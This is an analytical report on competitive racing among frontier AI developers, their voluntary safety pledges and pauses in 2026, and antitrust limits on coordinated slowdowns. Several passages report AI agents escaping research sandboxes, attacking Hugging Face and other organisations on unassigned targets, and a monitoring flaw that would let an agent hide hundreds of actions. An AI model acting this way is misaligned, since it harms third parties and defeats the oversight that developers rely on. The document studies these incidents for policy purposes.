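All three models suggest that danger rises with the number of companies. In Gan's scenario, two developers would put a share of 11 per cent into capability research and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Four or five would put in everything except their 5 per cent for safety, and the chance would rise to 81 per cent. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of companies. If each additional company instead adds its own danger, companies may do less research as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in every case calculated, up to five companies.

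The risk from competition does not by itself justify a government shutting companies down or merging them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that critics expect government intervention to protect established firms and their profits. A merger would also put power over AI in fewer hands.

The number of companies also affects whether extra resources make development safer. If there are few enough companies that AGI is still worth having, extra resources can make a company safer, because it can spend more on both safety and speed. With more companies than that, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources raise the risk. A restriction on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a small industry and lower it in a crowded one, though it would delay AGI in both.

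### Publishing everything, or auditing everyone

Gan finds that developers could end the race without a rule limiting research if they all published their capability findings immediately. Each developer's research would then advance everyone's models, so a developer that sped up would gain no advantage and would face the full danger it created. In Gan's model, research falls to the same level as under the common rule.

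Openness in practice falls well short of this. A company that publishes after six months keeps a six-month lead, and it may never publish its most valuable results. Foreign companies can also read what it publishes, a problem the model leaves out. Open-weight models do not necessarily meet the condition either, because a company can release the parameters and keep the training methods secret. The model also covers only the danger of AI escaping control, so it leaves out the harm that criminals could do with openly available methods.

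Audits are a more familiar remedy. The voluntary accord of September 2026 relies on internal controls and outside auditors, and sets no limit on speed. Gan tests what would happen if such audits made every developer raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent. Developers would respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, from 75 to about 54 per cent, but adding a common rule on pace would lower it to 4 per cent.

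If audits made safety research more productive instead, developers would cancel out 26 to 34 per cent of the gain by going faster. In the model, audits therefore reduce the danger but leave each company's reason to race intact. The model cannot show whether auditors would catch a particular fault in time, which is much of what people hope audits will do.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff period come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50 per cent research share is an assumption. Gan describes all three as illustrative inputs, so the paper provides no evidence that racing carries a 75 per cent risk.

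Gan's estimate of the strength of competition also rests on an assumption, which is that racing developers choose a 50 per cent research share. Gan calculated how much the market would have to reward a head start to make them do so. If the reward for speed were half as strong, they would choose a share of about 8 per cent and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent. If it were twice as strong, they would go as fast as possible. A study of how much an early lead has been worth to AI companies would therefore be more useful than a more precise model.

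The method fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no reward for speed can then produce the assumed 50 per cent share. The same danger is packed into less time, so each month is more dangerous and developers have more reason to hurry through. In a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals use 50 per cent would do better to stop almost completely or go at full speed than to match them. If the reward for speed stays at its original level, all three developers go at full speed.

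The method also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent. Below that level, impatience and the hazard externality alone push developers past a 50 per cent share, and the contest explains none of the gap. This limit is uncomfortably high, because surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for an extremely bad outcome. Gan replies that the model's probability should be higher than such estimates, since it assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. That is reasonable, but someone who thinks that even a full-speed takeoff would probably go well cannot use these results to attribute the race to the prize.

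The method also depends on how much waiting reduces the danger. It fails if a year's pause before takeoff would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the main scenario, or if more than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from models already in use.

The result is more robust to a slower takeoff. If takeoff would last 36 months without a common rule, the rule extends it to 84 months and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4 per cent. A common rule therefore still reduces the risk under many changes to the assumptions, but the size of the reduction varies greatly.

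### When companies can watch each other

Developers in Gan's model choose a research share and keep it. Real developers can speed up when a rival does, and expecting this might keep them all from speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh study this possibility in a model of two firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, which is slower than the firms' top speed. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

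Whether two competing firms race depends on how dangerous a race would be. If the danger is low, both race forever, because the extra profit is worth the risk. If it is high, racing forever is not stable, because a firm gains by waiting for safety to catch up even if its rival keeps racing. In between, racing and waiting are both stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

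One of their examples falls in this middle range. The leading firm has just reached the limit of what is safe, and its rival is slightly behind. If the leader slows down and the rival does the same after catching up, both are safe permanently and better off. If the rival keeps racing instead, the leader earns about 1.5 per cent less by slowing down than by racing. That small loss is enough to make the leader race, so the firms could end up in the worse outcome even if they agreed on which one they preferred.

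Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a rival learns about a new model only when the developer releases it, six months after building it. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that breaks its promise to stay level with safety can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. The rival can then start racing too but cannot erase the lead. In the middle range, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten it by reporting on models before release.

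This seems to contradict the 2016 model, in which knowing more about a rival made the race more dangerous. Teams in that model made one final choice, so information could only affect how much risk they took. Firms that can respond to one another can use information to deter cheating. Frontier developers are closer to this situation because they release new AI models often. A final race to a decisive breakthrough might be more like the 2016 model, because the loser would have no chance to respond.

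Fudenberg and Koh also give a reason to think a voluntary pledge on speed might not collapse as it does in Gan's model. The pledge could hold if companies believed the danger was high and could see each other's progress quickly. But Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, and each sees the other's capabilities exactly after the delay, whereas there are more than two real companies and they disagree about what test results mean.

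### What people in the field say

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fudenberg and Koh describe it as asking the US government to back work with other countries on the tools that pacing would require. The employees sought government help with something their employers could in principle do alone, which fits the idea that companies feel unable to slow down by themselves. But employees who sign an open letter are not a representative sample, and their signatures do not show how strong the competitive pressure is or whether it has changed any decision.

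*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a broader group of 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 types of risk over the next five years. Competitive dynamics received an average severity rating of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

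The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6 per cent if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. With "pragmatic" safeguards, which each expert had to imagine, the figure fell to 7 per cent. That was one of the largest drops of any risk, which may mean the experts consider racing easier to control than some other dangers. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with higher starting figures also had more room to fall.

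The question behind these numbers covered races between states as well as between companies, so the numbers do not isolate the effect of commercial rivalry. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and those who study racing may worry about it more than their colleagues do. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. Earlier research has found that specialists give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

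The experts also worried about too little competition. They rated the concentration of power and wealth through AI at 3.47, almost the same as competitive dynamics, and gave it an 18 per cent chance of catastrophic harm. Anyone who wants to ease competition by reducing the number of companies would have to weigh these two dangers against each other.

### Can rivalry make companies safer?

Competition often improves safety in ordinary markets. Car makers advertise crash-test results, and an airline with a bad safety record loses passengers. AI companies also sell to customers who want to avoid accidents. One expert in the Delphi study mentioned a story about an AI coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database. A business that read that story would have good reason to pay more for a reliable agent.

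The racing models largely leave out the commercial incentive to make products reliable. Gan leaves revenue from customers during the takeoff period out of the companies' goals, and a safer product does not help any company win the prize. If reliability brought in enough business, companies might choose more safety than the model predicts. The models therefore probably overstate how much racing adds to the risk of failures that customers can see.

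Reputation and the fear of regulation could also restrain companies. Another participant in the study by Saeri and colleagues thought that developers would want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, because the public and regulators would turn against the whole industry. This expert believed that a little coordination would help a lot. For instance, developers could jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another.

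Within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects its members' plants and compares their safety. Most of them were regional monopolies at the time, so a careful operator did not lose customers to a careless one. But AI companies compete for the same customers, so a company that stops to fix a problem may lose some of them for good.

Concern for reputation can fail to prevent accidents even in aviation, where safety is central to the product. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a committee of the US House of Representatives later named the pressure to compete with Airbus as one of the causes. Boeing lost billions of dollars and much of its reputation, but only after the crashes, because airlines and passengers had not been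 able to see the fault beforehand.

Customers are even less likely to notice a danger that falls on someone else, as in the attack on Hugging Face. They may reward a developer whose agents protect their data, but they have little reason to check how securely the developer tests unreleased models. Competition can therefore make AI products more reliable while leaving companies with too little reason to prevent the accidents described in the racing models.

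## Do companies' voluntary promises hold?

Frontier developers have made public promises about safety since 2023 and have mostly kept the easy ones, such as describing what their models can do. Promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous have been less reliable, because the two leading developers now allow themselves to relax their rules if rivals are less careful. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026, usually for a few weeks and after an accident, but each company decided for itself when to resume.

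### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people test their models for weaknesses by attacking them, to protect the trained parameters from theft, and to share information about dangers with one another and with governments. Nobody was responsible for checking whether they complied, and a company that broke a commitment faced no penalty.

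Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to catch insiders who might steal its models. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two of the researchers separately answered the questions for all 16 companies, agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI got 83 per cent, Anthropic 80 and Google 77, while Apple, the last to sign, got 13.

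Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. But every company reported what its models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, and reporting a model's abilities does also advertise it.

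These scores measure what companies publish, so a company that guards its models well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero, though it may have good security reasons for not publishing. Other scores are too generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images although they made no models that produce either. Meta earned a point on child protection for working with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms makes it impossible to detect abuse there.

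The scores also can't show whether the promises changed how companies behave. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. But the members may have had the promised practices in place before they signed.

Sixteen companies signed a stricter set of commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds, so a company that kept its promise might have to give up its next product. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories failed to publish a framework, including all three Chinese ones.

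The other twelve companies did publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores these documents on 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who is responsible for doing so. The scores were low, which the researchers say may be natural in such a young field. They also found much of the wording so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The study assesses what companies wrote, so a company could score well and then ignore its own framework.

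### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

A company can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep the risk acceptable, and Anthropic had committed to pause if it lacked those safeguards.

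Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

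Anthropic says it will delay in two situations. In the first, it has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could fit two years of past AI progress into a single year, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then delay for as long as it needs to make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same kind of argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

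Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which is when a pledge to pause would matter most. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped and the rest continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Gan's model partly supports this, since one developer's restraint achieved only about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if applied to all three. But Anthropic withdrew its pledge because it expected this pressure to come, and it wrote that the situation had not yet arisen.

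Anthropic's supporters and critics disagree about how firm the pledge ever was. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who takes significant responsibility for the change points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The writer concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself, and that this was Anthropic's fault. A commenter in the post's LessWrong discussion replied that the old text read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have stated the condition openly if it had meant one. Either way, rivals had little reason to rely on the pledge. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company's restraint slows its competitors only if they are convinced it will last.

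Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as the Greek outlet Liberal reported in *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

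The 2026 policy made Anthropic easier to monitor in some ways. The company must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it plans to have outside experts review these reports and publish their disagreements. About once a year, an outside firm will check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. These checks can show that the company did what the policy requires, but the policy requires less than it used to. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes an appendix of commitments about competitors.

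### What the companies stopped in 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code. For two weeks, it also paused *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that rewards a model when it succeeds at a task, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI wrote on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it used the pause to secure its research environments and expand its monitoring.

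OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's highest category of hacking ability. The pause was only partial, since smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement, and the company restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

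The measures were demanding. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. Staff who received the most serious kind of alert had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. A company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen less demanding measures. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to prevent another breakout, since one could expose it to lawsuits and stricter regulation.

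In September, within weeks of the earlier escape, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters reported during the pause that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

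Before it resumed training, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses. On 23 October, it announced that training had resumed three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had reported flaws they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. An agent could have used one of these flaws to hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

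Anthropic also had accidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

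### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed a more lasting slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted together on targets nobody had given them. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

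Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators so that outsiders could verify any promise about pace. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support for this because competition law may block such an agreement. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, and he did not propose halting training.

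Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support and that Trump rejected a slowdown. None of these replies committed a company to a slower pace.

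Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators, at least formally. Amodei reported in November that the evaluators had begun work (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, questions how independent such evaluators are. It says Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and that METR has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

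The November essay also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. The company wanted stronger protection against theft and better evidence that the model would behave as intended, and it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability research to safety and security work, while smaller research runs continued. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into more capable ones.

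Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The critic believes the company postponed something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus is therefore better evidence than the essay, but it shows only that the company delayed. Anthropic still decides when its safeguards are good enough.

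Amodei believes that voluntary action can spread between companies in what he calls a "race to the top". He tells people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in it. This is Amodei's own account, but anyone can check the example of OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators within days. The same pressure might not get companies to slow down, because a company that copies a rival's delay gives up a chance to overtake it.

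Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about commercial incentives but disputes that the industry should regulate itself, especially guided by a company that is winning the race. By November Amodei himself was asking for legislation, because he thought only a law could make all companies comply. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, UA.News reported.

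### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord has four layers of control:

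- The company monitors its models during training and use, above all for dangers involving hacking, biology and chemistry, and prevents them from entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and oversees the repairs.

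The accord has no legal force and no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also names no common auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply while one checks far less than the other. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could narrow that gap, and the text allows for governments later turning its measures into law.

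Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December, officials met the six companies and announced dates for their next steps. By 31 December, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will keep models from entering systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have their board committees meet, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

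It is too early to judge whether the companies will keep these promises. The dates make the accord more precise than the 2023 commitments. It will be easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor but harder to learn what the auditor found, because the milestones CNA lists do not include publishing the results.

### Two older industries

The American chemical and nuclear industries began to regulate themselves after terrible publicity. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association for chemical makers responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required all the association's members to adopt safety and environmental principles and codes. In its early years the programme had no compulsory outside inspections and no explicit penalties.

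King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, weighted chemicals by toxicity, and compared each firm with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because some firms join for the reputation and leave the effort to others. Because the study was observational, members may have differed from other firms in ways the records do not show.

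The programme may have worked better against accidents than against pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that membership reduced accidents. One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. If so, voluntary AI rules should also do more to prevent failures that hurt the developer or its customers than failures that hurt other people.

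After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers from other operators visits each plant and grades it. The public does not see the grades, but the chief executives of the other operators do, so a poor grade is embarrassing. It can also raise the plant's insurance premium.

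INPO also depended on a government regulator. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of the institute, recounts how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's two top executives left within months.

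American reactors became more reliable after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the government tightened its rules at the same time. Its inspections also did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

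Two industries are too few to show which feature mattered most. INPO had expert inspections, consequences for bad results, and a regulator that could close a plant, while early Responsible Care had none of these built in. The Peach Bottom case suggests that inspection and embarrassment were not enough by themselves. Nuclear operators also shared one reputation, and most were regional monopolies with no reason to hide their methods from one another.

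The White House Accord improves on early Responsible Care by requiring an outside audit. But each company chooses its own auditor, nobody compares the companies' results, and the accord gives no agency the power to stop a training run if the auditor finds something dangerous. Peer inspection would be harder than in the nuclear industry, since an engineer from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic could learn its most valuable secrets. Independent organisations such as METR could do the inspections instead and grade every developer by the same method, but someone would still need to act on a bad grade, as INPO did at Peach Bottom.

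## May competing developers lawfully agree on safety or pace?

American developers can already cooperate on much safety work, such as warning one another about attacks or paying for joint research. Agreeing to develop AI more slowly is legally much riskier, because a court could treat the agreement as a cartel even if the companies had good reasons for it. A lawsuit in California may lead to the first ruling on such agreements between AI companies.

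### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court applies the section only to unreasonable restraints. Courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways.

US courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, meaning they condemn them without studying their effects. Holland & Knight's examples include price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up a market and restricting output. A worthy cause does not excuse such an agreement. In 1990 the Supreme Court condemned a boycott by lawyers in Washington, D.C., who refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more, even though the Court was willing to assume that the old rates were too low and that higher pay had given the defendants better lawyers.

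Courts weigh most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. They ask how the agreement affects competition, whether it achieves something useful that the companies could not achieve separately, and whether a milder restriction would have been enough. In 1984 the Court used this method to judge a limit on how many college football games could appear on television, because sports teams must agree on some things to play at all. The Court still found the limit unlawful because it reduced the number of broadcasts and raised their price.

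Companies that break antitrust law can owe private plaintiffs three times their losses, and executives who join a cartel can go to prison for up to ten years.

Section 1 applies only to agreements. A developer that slows down on its own, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next flagship model, does not break it, even if rivals later decide to do the same. But companies can face legal action for signalling to each other in public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Its chief executive had used a call with investors to describe how the company would end a price war with its only rival.

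### Why a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

When competitors agree to produce less, customers have less to buy and no other supplier to turn to. A joint delay could similarly make AI customers wait longer for a better model, since no participating company would offer it sooner. Holland & Knight warns that a court could therefore see a pacing agreement as a restriction of output. If the court found that the agreement did nothing except restrict output, it would be illegal per se.

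The companies would answer that they were preventing a disaster. The Supreme Court heard a similar argument in 1978 from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society said competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not overrule that decision by arguing that competition was harmful.

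The engineers' rule did not make any particular building safer, whereas a delay could give researchers time to find faults in a particular model. Developers could therefore argue that they were improving the product, which courts may consider under the rule of reason. But much of the benefit of pacing would go to people who buy nothing from the developers, as Hugging Face's experience suggests. American courts look mainly at competition and customers, so their analysis does not easily account for the hazard externality, which is the strongest economic reason for a common limit.

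In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that would reduce exhaust pollution, and they settled without admitting guilt. An agreement to hold back a dangerous product has a better purpose, but a judge who knows of that case may want proof that the delay serves safety and does not just save money.

### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition in the EU, including agreements among American companies. Its list of examples includes limits on "technical development". An agreement can be exempt if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no unnecessary restrictions and leaves substantial competition in place.

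In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The three carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans the exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer at Geradin Partners, thinks Article 101 may allow carefully structured talks on common AI safety standards if they do not stop other companies from entering the market or growing. He sees more risk in an agreement that restricts innovation or puts newcomers at a disadvantage. An American waiver would not protect developers from the European Commission, so a joint limit on pace might need approval in both the United States and the European Union.

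### From sharing warnings to slowing down

Safety cooperation covers very different kinds of conduct. The table puts five of them in rough order of risk under American law.

| What the developers do together | Example | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share information on threats | One developer tells the others how its agents escaped from a test environment | Low, if it leaves out business plans |
| Do safety research | Several developers fund a laboratory to find ways of detecting deception by a model | Fairly low, if each remains free to do its own research |
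| Use common test methods | All measure hacking ability with the same tasks, and each decides how to respond to the results | Moderate, since the choice of tests could favour some companies |
| Set common release thresholds | Nobody releases a model that completes more than half of the tasks until it passes further checks | High |
| Limit their pace | Nobody trains a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power for a year | Very high |

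The legal risk rises sharply when companies move from sharing facts to agreeing on what each will do with its products. A release threshold could still be defended as a safety standard, especially if an independent body sets it and companies are free not to follow it. The companies would have to explain why it would not have been enough to publish the test results and let each developer decide.

Wording also matters, according to Holland & Knight. A court will view a promise to invest in safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together. But companies cannot make a joint slowdown lawful just by calling it research.

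Sharing the information that could make pacing work can also create a legal problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep to a safe speed only if each can quickly see whether the other is cheating. Members of a price cartel need to monitor each other for the same reason. The American Conservative makes this comparison, citing American railways that lobbied for published rates so that no company could secretly offer discounts. Embedded evaluators might reduce the problem by reporting to a government agency, or by confirming only that a developer had kept its promise, without passing its plans to rivals.

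### What the existing protections cover

Congress reduced the antitrust risk of joint research in 1984 through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which it extended to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge research ventures covered by the Act under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing an agreement, a plaintiff who wins can collect only the actual loss, not three times as much. In 2004, Congress gave similar protection to organisations that develop standards, but not to the companies that take part in them.

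A joint AI safety laboratory could benefit from the Act, but a pause in training probably would not, because the Act generally excludes agreements that limit what members sell or what other research they do.

Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a *business review*, in which the department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. In 2000, it told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research organisation for the power industry, that it would not challenge a plan for sharing cybersecurity information. The answer does not bind courts, state governments or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, a court might still find the department's reasoning persuasive.

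In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a policy statement that companies were unlikely to break competition law by sharing technical cybersecurity information, such as the signatures of an attack and ways to stop it. Mondaq calls the statement a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities but points out that it does not settle whether companies may coordinate their models' capabilities, release dates or speed of development.

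Congress went further in 2015 and exempted the exchange of signs of cyber threats, and defences against them, from antitrust law. It set the law to expire in 2025, so companies depend on Congress to keep renewing it. The exemption would probably cover data about AI agents breaking into a network, but it might not cover a discovery that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even though other developers would badly want to know.

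Companies also lack up-to-date general advice. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They were working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. He thought officials did not have to attend but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law.

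On 15 September, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared the talks to airlines cooperating on safety, NDTV Profit reported.

Amodei and Lehane could both be right. Current law probably allows companies to discuss attacks and safeguards, but Amodei also wanted them to coordinate limits on training. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

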